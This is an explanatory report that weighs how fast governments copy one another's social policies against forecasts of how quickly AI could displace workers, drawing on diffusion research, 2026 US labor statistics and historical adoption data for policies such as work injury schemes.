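# Whether policy diffusion between countries is fast enough for AI-driven labor shocks

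## What policy diffusion is and what would count as fast enough

Policy diffusion is the process by which some governments' earlier choices influence another government's policy. The governments may be countries, states or cities, and the policy may be as small as a tax rate or as large as a pension system. Political scientists first studied diffusion among US states, which they saw as laboratories whose successes other states could copy. Research across countries came later. Obinger, Schmitt and Starke point out in *Policy Diffusion and Policy Transfer in Comparative Welfare State Research* that welfare state scholars treated countries as independent units for many years.

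Artificial intelligence could cause a labor shock, in which workers lose jobs or earnings faster than they move into other work. If one country found a good way to support these workers, others could copy it, which is usually easier than inventing a policy of their own. But governments have taken anywhere from a few weeks to most of a century to copy one another's social policies, and workers who have lost their wages need support soon.

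*The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) defines policy diffusion as occurring when a country's policy decisions depend systematically on other countries' earlier choices. Later work has largely kept this definition. *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi, 2012) adds that diffusion is a process, not an outcome. Countries can influence one another for decades without becoming more alike. Whether their policies converge depends much on what spreads. Chile's private pension system was a finished design that other governments could adopt with few changes, while universal health coverage was a general aim, and the countries that pursued it wrote quite different laws.

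### The four mechanisms

Researchers usually sort these influences into learning, emulation, competition and coercion.

In learning, policymakers use another government's experience to estimate what a policy would do at home. Gilardi cites the Children's Health Insurance Program in the United States, which each state ran in its own way. The political scientist Craig Volden found that states tended to copy other states where the share of poor children without insurance had fallen. In emulation, a government adopts a policy because respectable governments have it, even without evidence that it works. From the late 1970s, the World Health Organization promoted universal health coverage as a proper goal for every country, and Kurt Weyland found that this norm played a part in Latin America's health reforms.

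Competition arises when governments try to attract or keep economic resources. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) gives the classic example from social policy. An American state that pays generous welfare benefits may fear becoming a "welfare magnet" for poor people from elsewhere, so it has a reason to pay no more than its neighbors. The effect seems weaker across countries than the theory predicts. Gilardi finds no general race to the bottom in social protection and points to domestic politics as a filter on competitive pressure.

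Coercion is pressure from a stronger party, usually through conditions on money or membership. For example, a lender such as the World Bank may require a pension reform in return for its help. It is unclear whether this works. Gilardi reports that the political scientist Sarah Brooks found no relationship between World Bank lending and pension reform in Latin America, the rich countries or the post-communist ones. He also warns that lenders concentrate on reluctant governments, which makes their pressure look weaker than it is. Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2021) note in *Theorizing policy diffusion* that coercion is the most contested of the four mechanisms, partly because a government that gives in to threats has not chosen freely.

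In practice, the mechanisms are hard to tell apart. A government that follows its neighbor may have learned from it, competed with it or wanted to resemble it, and Blatter and colleagues complain that researchers have linked the same indicators to different mechanisms. Researchers have better support for the claim that governments influence one another than for their explanations of why.

### Learning and other imitation

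Imitation means any copying of another government's policy, whatever the reason. Learning is the kind of imitation that rests on evidence of how the policy worked. (Shipan and Volden use "imitation" more narrowly, for what most authors call emulation.)

Shipan and Volden distinguish learning from emulation by what officials focus on. Officials who learn study how a policy passed, whether it worked, and how it affected the politicians behind it. In emulation, they focus on the other government and want to be like it. Shipan and Volden compare learning to a child keeping away from a stove after seeing someone burn a hand on it, and emulation to a child jumping off a roof because an older brother did.

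Shipan and Volden tested the difference between learning and emulation on smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They counted a city as having a chance to learn when many other cities in its state already had the same restriction, and as emulating when it followed the nearest larger city. They found both patterns, but emulation faded sooner, and big cities learned more and emulated less than small ones. Their measure of learning is indirect, because they could not observe success city by city and used wide adoption without repeal as a substitute.

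When governments copy a policy without learning about its effects, they can copy even the parts that make no sense for them. Gilardi retells a case in which Venezuela copied Mexico's tax blacklist so closely that the Venezuelan law referred to the Mexican constitution and blacklisted Venezuela, which had been on Mexico's list. Governments that do look at results can still choose badly. After Chile privatized its pensions in 1981, savings rose sharply, and other Latin American governments took this as proof of success. It later became clear that the rise had mainly other causes.

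Emulation can be faster than learning because a government can copy a program as soon as another country adopts it, while learning requires waiting until the program has produced results and someone has measured them. Experiments have since tested how much such evidence influences officials, but however closely they follow it, they can learn only from programs that someone has already tried.

### From news to decision

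In policy diffusion, information about a policy first reaches a second government, which then decides what to do. Most studies record only the decision, but *Vertical Diffusion and the Policy-Making Process* cautions that officials who do not adopt a policy may still know about it.

Gilardi, Shipan and Wueest (2016), in *The Diffusion of Policy Perceptions*, argue that between one place adopting a policy and another following, there is a stage in which people in the second form a view of the policy. In *Policy Diffusion* (2018), they analyzed some 52,000 newspaper paragraphs on smoking bans from 49 American states and identified which other states each state usually follows. Bans in those states predicted how much local newspapers wrote about practical consequences, but not how much they wrote about the arguments of principle, which were freedom and health. Policies elsewhere can therefore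 change the local debate well before the law changes, or even if it never does.

For the decision itself, Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, offer a simple model. Let U(old) and U(new) be what a government gains from the existing policy and from the new one, in votes and in closeness to its own preferences. Let m and n, each between 0 and 1, be how well the old and the new policy work. C is the cost of finding the new policy and putting it in place, and p is the chance that the reform gets through. A government that attempts the reform can expect

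p × n × U(new) + (1 − p) × m × U(old) − C

and it will try if this exceeds m × U(old), which it has already. The condition simplifies to

n × U(new) − m × U(old) > C / p

Evidence from abroad mainly changes n, and it may also reduce the searching that goes into C. It does little to raise p, which falls as more parties, chambers or courts can block a law. Faster communication therefore shortens the time a government takes to learn about a foreign policy much more than the time it takes to decide whether to adopt it.

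### Why simultaneous laws do not prove influence

A common shock is an event that hits many people or countries at once and can make them act alike without influencing one another. *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy* (2024) recalls an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which everyone on a street opens an umbrella when a shower starts. Their behavior looks social, but they are responding to the rain, not copying each other. Braun and Gilardi call the pattern that a common shock produces "spurious diffusion". For instance, ageing populations and slower growth put pension reform before most rich-country governments within the same few decades, and would have done so even if none had known what the others were doing.

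Their model shows why an observer who knows only the date of a reform cannot tell whether learning from abroad or a shock caused it. In an invented example, both policies are worth 10 to the government, the old one works at m = 0.5 and the new one at an expected n = 0.6, and the reform costs 1 and has an even chance of passing. The left side of the condition is then 1 and the right side is 2, so the government does not attempt the reform. If good news from abroad raises n to 0.8, the left side becomes 3 and the government attempts it. If n instead stays at 0.6 but a wave of layoffs overwhelms the old policy and lowers m to 0.3, the left side is also 3, and the government attempts the same reform in the same year.

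Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing governments that learn only from their own trials with governments that also learn from one another's. They showed that much of the accepted evidence of diffusion could have come from governments learning only from their own trials.

Statistical studies try to address this problem with a spatial lag, a weighted average of other countries' policies in the previous year. The weights reflect a relationship between countries, such as a shared border or competition for the same export markets. If the average still predicts a country's choice after the researcher controls for domestic conditions and worldwide pressures, influence is the more likely explanation. Gilardi describes a study of 182 countries by Beth Simmons and Zachary Elkins that found such effects in economic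 policy among countries that compete for capital and among countries with the same main religion. But an unmeasured shock that affects similar countries at the same time will still look like influence.

AI would itself be a common shock. If a dozen countries passed laws on AI job loss within one year, they might have copied one another, or each might have responded to the shock independently. The difference would matter little to workers, but it matters for forecasting, because a wave of laws that followed a shared emergency is poor evidence of how fast governments copy one another when there is none.

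### Four delays between a lost job and a payment

Passing a law is also only one step toward paying workers. Four delays come between a worker losing a job and receiving new money.

Officials have to recognize a problem before they can respond to it. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Brookings, builds on the work of the political scientist John Kingdon, who treated problem recognition as its own stream in politics, independent of the search for solutions. Job losses can mount for some time before officials see them as more than an ordinary downturn, and until then, ready-made solutions do not help.

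Adoption means passing a first national law or decree that creates a program. Delivery means building the registers, identity checks and payment channels through which a benefit reaches people. Brookings stresses that serious obstacles can arise after adoption and often leave a gap between a policy and its results. Coverage is the share of people at risk who are entitled to the benefit or receive it. A program can pay its members promptly and still leave out the self-employed, people with short work records or anyone whose employer never registered them. Covering them may require further laws.

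Suppose a government recognizes the problem 9 months after the first layoffs. Parliament passes a law 9 months later, in month 18, which is the date a historian collecting adoption dates would record. The responsible agency needs another 6 months to start paying, so employees get their money in month 24. The law leaves out freelancers until an amendment covers them in month 48.

Most research on the speed of diffusion, including the adoption curves that plot the share of countries with a policy over time, relies on such dates, which measure only the adoption delay. This research may also make diffusion look more successful than it is. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, observe that researchers tend to pick policies that many governments adopted, so policies that didn't spread are left out. Studies that end too early also miss later adoptions.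 A well-known analysis of American state lotteries stopped in 1986, when 27 states had one, but by 2013 the number was 44.

The delays need not run one after another. A government can build a payment system before it needs one. It can also pass a law with a trigger, a rule that starts or extends a benefit when an indicator such as the unemployment rate passes a set level. Once the shock arrives, a trigger removes most of the wait for recognition and adoption.

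### The test

A response is fast enough if adequate payments reach most displaced workers before their savings and existing benefits run out. A payment is adequate if it keeps a household above its own country's poverty line, and "most" means more than half. For a single worker the condition is a sum:

recognition + adoption + delivery + coverage ≤ months of existing benefits + months of savings

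The right-hand side varies widely between countries. The table gives the usual maximum duration of unemployment insurance (public cash payments to people who lose their jobs) in four of them. The last column applies the invented case above, in which new money arrives 24 months after the layoff.

| Country | Usual maximum duration of benefits | Months that savings must bridge |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 weeks in most states, as little as 12 in a few | 18 or more |
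| United Kingdom | 6 months | 18 |
| Germany | 12 months, rising to 24 from age 58 | 12, falling to none |
| Denmark | 2 years within a three-year period | none |

These are upper limits, and they apply only to people who have made enough contributions. In Britain, Germany and Denmark, means-tested assistance can follow, usually at a lower level. In much of the world, workers normally have no insurance and rely only on savings from the start.

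The test concerns most displaced workers, so the result depends as much on how quickly people lose their jobs as on how quickly the law takes effect. Suppose that every worker has six months of benefits and no savings, that nobody finds new work, and that adequate payments to everyone start in month 24. Workers who lose their jobs in the first 18 months run out of money before the payments start. If the layoffs are spread evenly over ten years, these workers are 15% of the total, and the response passes. If the same layoffs are spread evenly over two years, the share rises to 75%, and the response fails.

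## How quickly AI could displace workers

AI had not displaced workers on a mass scale by early December 2026, at least in the United States, which has the most detailed recent data. Unemployment there was 4.0% in November (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and the unemployment rate fell because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million in a year.

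Economists interpret these figures in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg, whom Rainey quotes, sees an economy at full employment, where most people who want a job have one, so employers have few left to hire. But the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it excludes anyone who has given up. Retirement and lower immigration also shrink a labor force, and the monthly figures do not show whether AI played any part.

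### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence of an effect concerns early-career workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take over an occupation's tasks. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025 the shortfall was 15%.

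Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose about 6% over the period, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose about 4%.

The shortfall arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. This is a problem for any policy triggered by layoffs, because a graduate who never gets a first job is not counted as laid off and usually has not paid the contributions that unemployment insurance requires.

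Researchers dispute how much of this AI caused, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive. In support of a role for AI, they find that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and that allowing for sensitivity to interest rates changes almost nothing. The case weakens when they allow for the share of college graduates in each occupation, which shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from about 18 percentage points to 9. Something else may have hurt graduate jobs, such as the pandemic's damage to schooling. Or education may be part of how AI affects jobs, since language models are good at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach.

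The timing is also ambiguous. During the pandemic, employment of young workers in exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations. It has since fallen 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain and came before ChatGPT's release. The other 17 came afterwards and are harder to attribute to the pandemic.

Other studies have found less evidence that AI is displacing workers. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews several of them. Chandar, who also co-wrote the payroll study, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in a monthly government survey. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job postings in exposed occupations had declined since spring 2022, but about equally for junior and senior roles. They argue that any general hiring slowdown hits young people hardest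 because they are the ones looking for a first job.

Young people probably do face a real decline in office work, but the 19% figure should not be applied to the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP payroll records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. But in professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly match, at 23 and 21 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a Census Bureau study by Lee Tucker that found a consistent pattern in government records.

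### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026, down 41% from the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). The cuts they attributed to AI rose from 54,694 in the first eleven months of 2025 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report*, 2025) to 142,393 in the same months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts. November 2026 accounted for 20,992 of these, according to Challenger figures reported by the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026), which is also the source for the 2026 total.

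These numbers are small compared with the 6.9 million people who were unemployed in November, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Even if every worker in the 2026 AI count were still out of work, they would make up about 2% of the unemployed.

The count can be too high or too low. It records announced cuts, and CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, warns that the count does not separate cuts due soon from those due much later. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Employers also choose which reason to give, and a company with falling sales may prefer to cite AI. But the count leaves out people firms never hired, who account for most of the shortfall in the payroll data.

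The number of job cuts that employers blame on AI also varies widely from month to month. It was 38,579 in May, about 1,300 in October and 16 times as many in November, so a single month's figure is not very informative. The change in which employers cite AI may be more informative. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that the latest announcements came from makers of consumer products and insurers as well as technology companies.

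### Adoption and labor's share of income

One reason for the small effects is that most firms do not yet use AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (*Fortune*, 2026) reports Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use it, though the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. If AI replaces workers where firms adopt it, most of the losses would be yet to come.

Labor's share of income, the part of national income paid to employees in wages and benefits, could show a change that job counts miss. If firms replaced workers with software, or threatened to do so to hold down wages, more income would go to owners. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (*International Business Times*, 2026) puts the share at 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, so 2026 is likely to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But the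 share was falling long before ChatGPT, and economists have also blamed trade, weaker unions and the growth of very large firms. In the payroll data, base pay has changed little with exposure to AI.

### Forecasts

Published forecasts range from a slow reshuffling of jobs to AI that outperforms experts at almost everything within about two years.

One of the slower estimates comes from the Institute for Employment Research, part of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. Zika, Hassemer and colleagues (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, modeled the effects of AI on the German economy over 15 years. About 800,000 jobs disappear by 2040 and about as many new ones appear, according to Particle.news' *IAB Forecast*. Germany has roughly 46 million people in work, so the losses come to less than 2% of jobs over the whole period, with about 53,000 lost each year. heise online's *AI to drive economic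 growth despite shrinking population* reports a gain of about 110,000 jobs in IT and information services and a loss of 120,000 in areas such as business services. Some workers would therefore face difficult moves even though total employment is stable, since a clerk from the shrinking sector may not be able to do the work in the growing one. These figures describe one scenario, which is a weaker claim than a prediction.

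German companies expected somewhat faster change. *A Quarter of Companies in Germany Expect Job Cuts* (2025), a survey by the Munich research institute ifo, found that 27% of firms expected AI to lead to job cuts within five years, with an average cut of about 8% at those firms. If they are of typical size, the cuts would amount to about 2% of all jobs. The firms answered by June 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since.

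Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned of far larger losses. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He knows the technology well, but he has a commercial interest in it and did not publish a labor market model with the warning.

The shortest timelines are for AI capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. Its forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

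### Why capability dates are not job-loss dates

A forecast of AI capabilities is not enough to predict when people will lose their jobs. Once a model can do a task, a firm still has to find out whether it is reliable enough, connect it to the firm's systems and records, settle who is liable for mistakes, and reorganize work around it. The firm then has to decide what to do with the time saved.

A firm whose workers become more productive with AI may decide to produce more instead of cutting jobs. Suppose ten programmers meet the demand for a firm's software, and AI doubles what each of them can write. The firm needs only five programmers if demand stays the same, but fifteen if lower prices triple demand. More generally, Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that higher productivity can lower or raise employment in an occupation, depending on how strongly demand responds.

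Software also shows how long the gap between AI's progress and job losses can be. AI's score on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, according to figures that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. By mid-2026, ADP's client firms still employed more people overall in the occupations most exposed to AI than they had before ChatGPT, but fewer young people.

However, past delays may be a poor guide to future ones. AI that matched experts at nearly everything could do much of the work of installing itself, and a firm can add software agents faster than it can build a factory. Job losses can also come before the capability does. A manager who expects to need fewer junior analysts in two years has a reason to stop hiring them now. A forecast that AI will match top experts by 2028 is therefore compatible with mass job losses that year, losses spread over the following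 decade, or something in between.

### The China shock

Economists often use the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports into the United States around the time China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, as a measured case of displacement. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2016) estimates that it eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. That is an average of at most 200,000 a year, in an economy with more than 130 million jobs.

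The losses did lasting damage because they were concentrated in particular places. Many of the American furniture, clothing, toy and electronics makers that competed with Chinese factories were clustered in towns in the South and Midwest where they were the main employers. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that import competition leveled off around 2010, but that the areas most exposed to it still had lower employment rates and incomes per person in 2019. Relatively few workers had moved away, and many had stopped working.

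The number of jobs in these areas eventually recovered, but *Places versus People* (2025), by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues, shows that the new jobs went mostly to immigrants and to young adults who had been below working age when the shock hit. These jobs were in services such as health care, education and retail, and few former factory workers moved into them. An economy can therefore replace lost jobs without helping the people who lost them, which is a reason for caution about the balanced totals in the German scenario.

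AI would probably affect different places than factory job losses did. In the payroll data, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell about 21% in the West and 13% in the Northeast, compared with 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. Large cities with many kinds of employers usually absorb job losses better than factory towns, but that advantage depends on other occupations still hiring, and AI could reduce hiring in many office occupations at once.

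### Three illustrative speeds

To compare job losses with the pace of policy, the table spreads the same loss evenly over 15, 5 and 2 years. The assumption is that AI eliminates 10% of jobs, a share chosen to be large enough to strain existing benefits, and that the people who held those jobs do not soon find comparable ones. The November figures imply that about 165 million Americans are in work, so the loss would be about 16.5 million jobs.

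| Speed | Share of jobs lost each year | US jobs lost each month | Forecasts with similar timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0.7% | about 90,000 | Zika and colleagues |
| 5 years | 2% | about 275,000 | ifo; Amodei's later dates |
| 2 years | 5% | about 690,000 | Amodei's earlier dates; AI Futures Project, if firms adopt AI almost at once |

The German sources match the assumed timing but expect much smaller losses. Of these forecasts, only Amodei's warning comes close to the assumed size. The AI Futures Project's forecast supports the 2-year speed only if firms also put the new systems to work within months, and the delays so far are evidence against that.

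Even at the slowest of the three speeds, AI would eliminate about 1.1 million American jobs a year, roughly six times the number lost each year to the China shock.

The cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2026 averaged about 13,000 a month, a seventh of the 15-year pace, but they were 2.6 times as numerous as a year earlier. If they kept growing at that rate, they would reach the 15-year pace in about two years and the 5-year pace in a little over three. However, one year of growth in such an erratic series is weak evidence of a trend. Losses would probably also be uneven. They might start slowly and bunch together later, which would leave governments less time than an even pace would.

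### How AI job loss may differ from a recession

Most income support for the unemployed is designed for temporary job losses. In a recession, customers spend less and firms lay people off. When spending recovers, the firms hire again, often for the same kind of work, and a few months of benefits can cover much of the wait. But a recovery in spending does not restore a job that software has taken over. The worker has to find another occupation, which may require training and may pay less. Former factory workers often failed to make that change after the China shock.

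AI job loss would also be hard to identify. When a factory closes because of imports, the closing date and the workers affected are known. An office that adopts AI may leave three vacancies unfilled, merge two teams a year later and then lay off staff in a bad quarter, and nobody could say exactly which of those jobs were lost to AI. If a benefit were reserved for workers displaced by AI, officials would have to decide who qualified. The United States had that difficulty with Trade Adjustment Assistance, its program for workers displaced by imports, which required an official finding that trade had contributed to the job loss.

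Even general labor statistics may only weakly reflect displacement, because young people who stay in education and older workers who retire early do not count as unemployed. In November 2026, American payrolls and the unemployment rate fell together, so a policy trigger tied to that rate would have indicated an improving labor market while payrolls shrank, whatever the cause of the decline.

AI-driven job losses may also affect public finances differently from a recession. A recession makes a country poorer for a time, whereas AI could raise output while destroying jobs, which could leave more money to support displaced workers. But in many countries payroll contributions fund unemployment insurance, and these would shrink as employers spent less on wages. Governments would then have to raise more from profits or other income.

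Finally, AI could reach many countries almost simultaneously, because companies can release a new model in most of the world on the same day. The 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic also reached many countries at nearly the same time, while Chinese competition spread over a decade and hit some regions much harder than others. If AI-driven job losses followed everywhere at once, no country would have a tested remedy for the others to copy, but the losses are more likely to be staggered. Countries with high wages and many office workers have the most to gain from automation and may lose jobs first, along with poorer countries that run call centers and back offices for them. Places where most people farm, build or trade informally would probably lose jobs later.

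## How long ten social policies took to spread worldwide

The spread of older social policies gives a rough idea of how long governments might take to copy one another's responses to AI-driven job losses. Researchers at the University of Bremen have collected the years in which 164 countries with more than 500,000 inhabitants first adopted social policies. The table shows the figures for ten of these policies, taken from *Critical Summary and Concluding Remarks* (Schmitt and Obinger, 2021). The standard deviation measures how widely the adoption years are scattered around their mean, so a small one means countries adopted the policy close together in time.

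| Policy | First adoption | Mean year | Standard deviation (years) | Share of countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory education | 1739 | 1927 | 56.5 | 94% |
| Work injury schemes | 1854 | 1932 | 26.1 | 97% |
| Health care systems | 1883 | 1953 | 31.9 | 98% |
| Paid maternity leave | 1884 | 1948 | 26.7 | 93% |
| Workplace childcare | 1902 | 1951 | 25.5 | 60% |
| Adult basic education | 1921 | 1986 | 19.4 | 79% |
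| Child benefits | 1926 | 1956 | 21.8 | 55% |
| Long-term care | 1948 | 1991 | 17.6 | 29% |
| International convention against job discrimination | 1959 | 1979 | 17.0 | 95% |
| Job protection for LGBTQ+ workers | 1985 | 2005 | 7.6 | 40% |

Work injury schemes, paid maternity leave and child benefits are the closest of the ten policies to income support for displaced workers. Unemployment insurance is not in the table. Mossig and Obinger's *Mapping Global Dynamics of Social Policy* reports that it came late in most countries and that only about half have it.

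### The adoption curve

When a policy is new, governments have few examples to copy, and few adopt it. Adoption speeds up as examples accumulate and slows again when few countries are left. The share of adopters therefore often follows an S-shaped curve over time, as it did for many of the ten policies. The simplest curve of this kind is the logistic curve:

F(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − m) / s))

Here F(t) is the share of eventual adopters that have the policy by year t, and exp is the exponential function. The midpoint m is the year in which that share reaches one half. The scale s, also in years, is larger when adoption is slower.

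The curve passes 10% about 2.2 × s years before the midpoint and 90% about 2.2 × s years after it, so the 10-to-90 time is about 4.4 × s. The standard deviation of a logistic curve is about 1.81 × s, so the table is enough to estimate s.

For work injury schemes, s is 26.1 / 1.81, or about 14.4 years, so adoption takes about 63 years to rise from 10% to 90%. With the midpoint at the mean year, 1932, that period runs from about 1900 to about 1964. At the slowest of the three speeds, AI might eliminate a tenth of jobs in 15 years. Even where the adoption curve is steepest, only about a quarter of the eventual adopters act within that time.

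The same calculation gives 65 years for paid maternity leave and 53 for child benefits. These results fit the remark in *An agent-based model of the 2020 international policy diffusion* (2023) that policies have mostly spread over decades or even centuries.

The International Labour Organization's (ILO) 1958 convention against job discrimination spread faster. The standard deviation of 17.0 years gives an s of about 9.4 and a 10-to-90 time of about 41 years. But ratifying a convention does not require a government to build a payment system. The logistic curve also fits this case badly, because it puts the 10% mark in 1958, a year before the first ratification. The curve is symmetrical, but many countries ratified early and others followed slowly. The estimates are useful for comparing decades with years, but not for much finer comparisons.

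### Late independence and unfinished curves

*Networks and Geographies of Global Social Policy Diffusion* (Windzio, Mossig and colleagues, 2022) follows the same 164 territories from 1880 onward, although many of today's countries had no government of their own for much of the period. Slovenia, for example, counts as a separate unit even in the decades when it belonged to Yugoslavia. A colony could not decide to copy its neighbor's law, so the 63 years include time before some territories became independent.

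Independent governments adopted work injury laws faster than the 63-year estimate suggests. By 1922, 50 of the 71 states that existed at the time (70%) had such a law, according to Breznau (2021), in *Communism, slavery and social policy*. The logistic curve for all eventual adopters, including states that did not yet exist, is at only 33% in that year. Still, three in ten existing states had no work injury law 68 years after the first one was passed, and the share with a law did not reach 100% until 2005.

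Adoption dates also depend on how colonial laws are counted. The Bremen researchers count a law passed under colonial rule as a territory's first law. WeSISpedia's *Work-injury. Introduction year of first law as independent nation-state* describes a separate series for independent states, which dates a colonial law that stayed in force to the year of independence. A colony that received a law in 1935 and kept it at independence in 1960 would thus appear 25 years later in the second series, even though the same law had covered its workers throughout.

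Policies that are still spreading have the opposite problem, because they look faster than they are. If a researcher had measured the spread of work injury schemes in 1932, at the midpoint of the logistic curve, the data would have left out the later adopters. The standard deviation would have been about 17 years instead of 26, and the estimated 10-to-90 time would have been 41 years instead of 63. The estimate for a policy halfway through its spread is therefore about a third too short.

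This could affect the estimate for long-term care, which 29% of countries have adopted. Its 10-to-90 time is about 43 years if no more countries adopt it, but about 66 years if only half of the eventual adopters have done so.

### Development or diffusion

Slow imitation may not be the only reason the policies spread slowly. A farming country has few factory accidents to insure against, so it may not need an accident insurance law until it industrializes. The spread of industry alone could have produced an S-shaped adoption curve, so the curve doesn't show whether imitation was the cause.

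*Prerequisites Versus Diffusion* (Collier and Messick, 1975) compared the two explanations by studying the first social security program, usually for work injuries, in each of 59 countries that controlled their own domestic policy when they adopted it. The study excluded 65 countries that lacked this control, including almost all of sub-Saharan Africa.

Countries adopted their first program at very different levels of economic development, which suggests that development did not determine the timing. The share of workers in agriculture at adoption ranged from 9% in the United Kingdom to 91% in Saudi Arabia. Income per person, in dollars of about 1930, ranged from $19 in Ethiopia to $596 in the United States. There may have been a minimum level of development, since no country adopted its first program with more than 91% of its workers in agriculture, but such a low minimum explains little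 of the timing.

Later adopters tended to be less developed when they adopted than earlier adopters had been. The correlation between the year of adoption and the share of workers in agriculture was 0.61 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Collier and Messick took this as evidence of diffusion, since poorer countries seemed to be following richer ones without waiting to reach the same level of development.

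The direction of the spread changed. Up to 1901, social security moved from less to more industrialized countries. Germany started in 1883, and the United Kingdom, which was more advanced, followed in 1897. One explanation is that the British believed more strongly in self-reliance, while the German state was eager to win its workers' loyalty. Between 1908 and 1922 the programs spread by region, and rich and poor countries in Europe and Latin America adopted them at nearly the same time. After 1922 they spread mostly from more to less developed countries.

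Austria copied Germany's programs down to technical details, and Italy combined French and Belgian laws in 1898, which is direct evidence of imitation. But poorer countries may also have had their own reasons to adopt early. Collier and Messick note that contributions are an easy tax to collect, that governments could invest the money as they liked, and that the programs could weaken labor movements. Their sample includes only countries that eventually adopted a program, so it is of little use for explaining what held others back.

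The United States shows how long a government can know about a policy before adopting it. In 1911 the US Commissioner of Labor published a 2,749-page study of European workers' insurance, but national social security legislation followed only in the mid-1930s. But 45 states had some form of work injury insurance by 1920, so the national date makes American workers look less protected than they were.

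Work injury programs took seven decades to reach all 59 of these self-governing countries, so late independence does not fully explain slow adoption. Differences in need probably explain part of it, and AI could create a need for new support in many countries within a much shorter period than industrialization did.

### Neighbors and democracy

The Bremen researchers tested which connections between countries predicted adoption. They measured each country's exposure, a form of spatial lag, as the weighted share of other countries that already had the policy. For geographical proximity, the weight is 1 divided by the distance between capitals. Suppose there are only two other countries, with capitals 500 and 1,000 kilometers away, and only the nearer one has adopted the policy. Its weight is twice the other's, so exposure is two thirds, compared with one half if both countries counted equally.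 The researchers calculated exposure through trade, colonial ties and cultural similarity in the same way.

Proximity to earlier adopters was the best predictor of adoption overall. Nate Breznau and Felix Lanver's chapter on work injury laws, in the volume by Windzio and colleagues, covers 150 countries between 1880 and 2010. A country surrounded by adopters was about 31 times as likely to pass its first law in a given year as one with few adopters nearby. The true figure could be anywhere from a few times to about 50 times, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

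Democratization also raised the odds of adoption, by a factor of about 1.2 for each additional point on a scale from 0 to 9. A five-point rise would therefore multiply the odds by about 2.5 (1.2 to the fifth power). The chapter's figure of a sixfold increase is wrong because odds ratios compound. The odds were also about 2.2 times as high in the years around a state's founding, which supports the suspicion that late independence delayed many laws. Income per person had no clear effect of its own, although countries that were richer in 1900 tended to adopt earlier.

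Other connections mattered for some policies. Schmitt and Obinger report that workplace childcare rules were especially common in former French colonies, and that the ILO's advocacy and technical help promoted paid maternity leave. *The Global Emergence of Social Protection* (Obinger, Schmitt and colleagues, 2015), an earlier study of 177 territories from 1820 to 2013, found that regional diffusion and ILO membership mattered in every region and period.

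Nearby countries trade more, exchange more migrants and often share a language, so Schmitt and Obinger call proximity a catch-all indicator. It does not show which of these ties leads governments to follow their neighbors. Common shocks, such as regional wars and recessions, may also account for some of the effect. If the pattern holds for AI, a successful program would reach neighboring countries sooner than distant ones, even if the distant ones had more similar labor markets.

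### Whether newer policies spread faster

The standard deviations are smaller for newer policies, partly because their records are shorter. Job protection for LGBTQ+ workers began in 1985, and the Bremen figures appeared in 2021. Even if countries had adopted it at a steady rate over those 36 years, the standard deviation would have been only about 10 years, not much higher than the actual 7.6.

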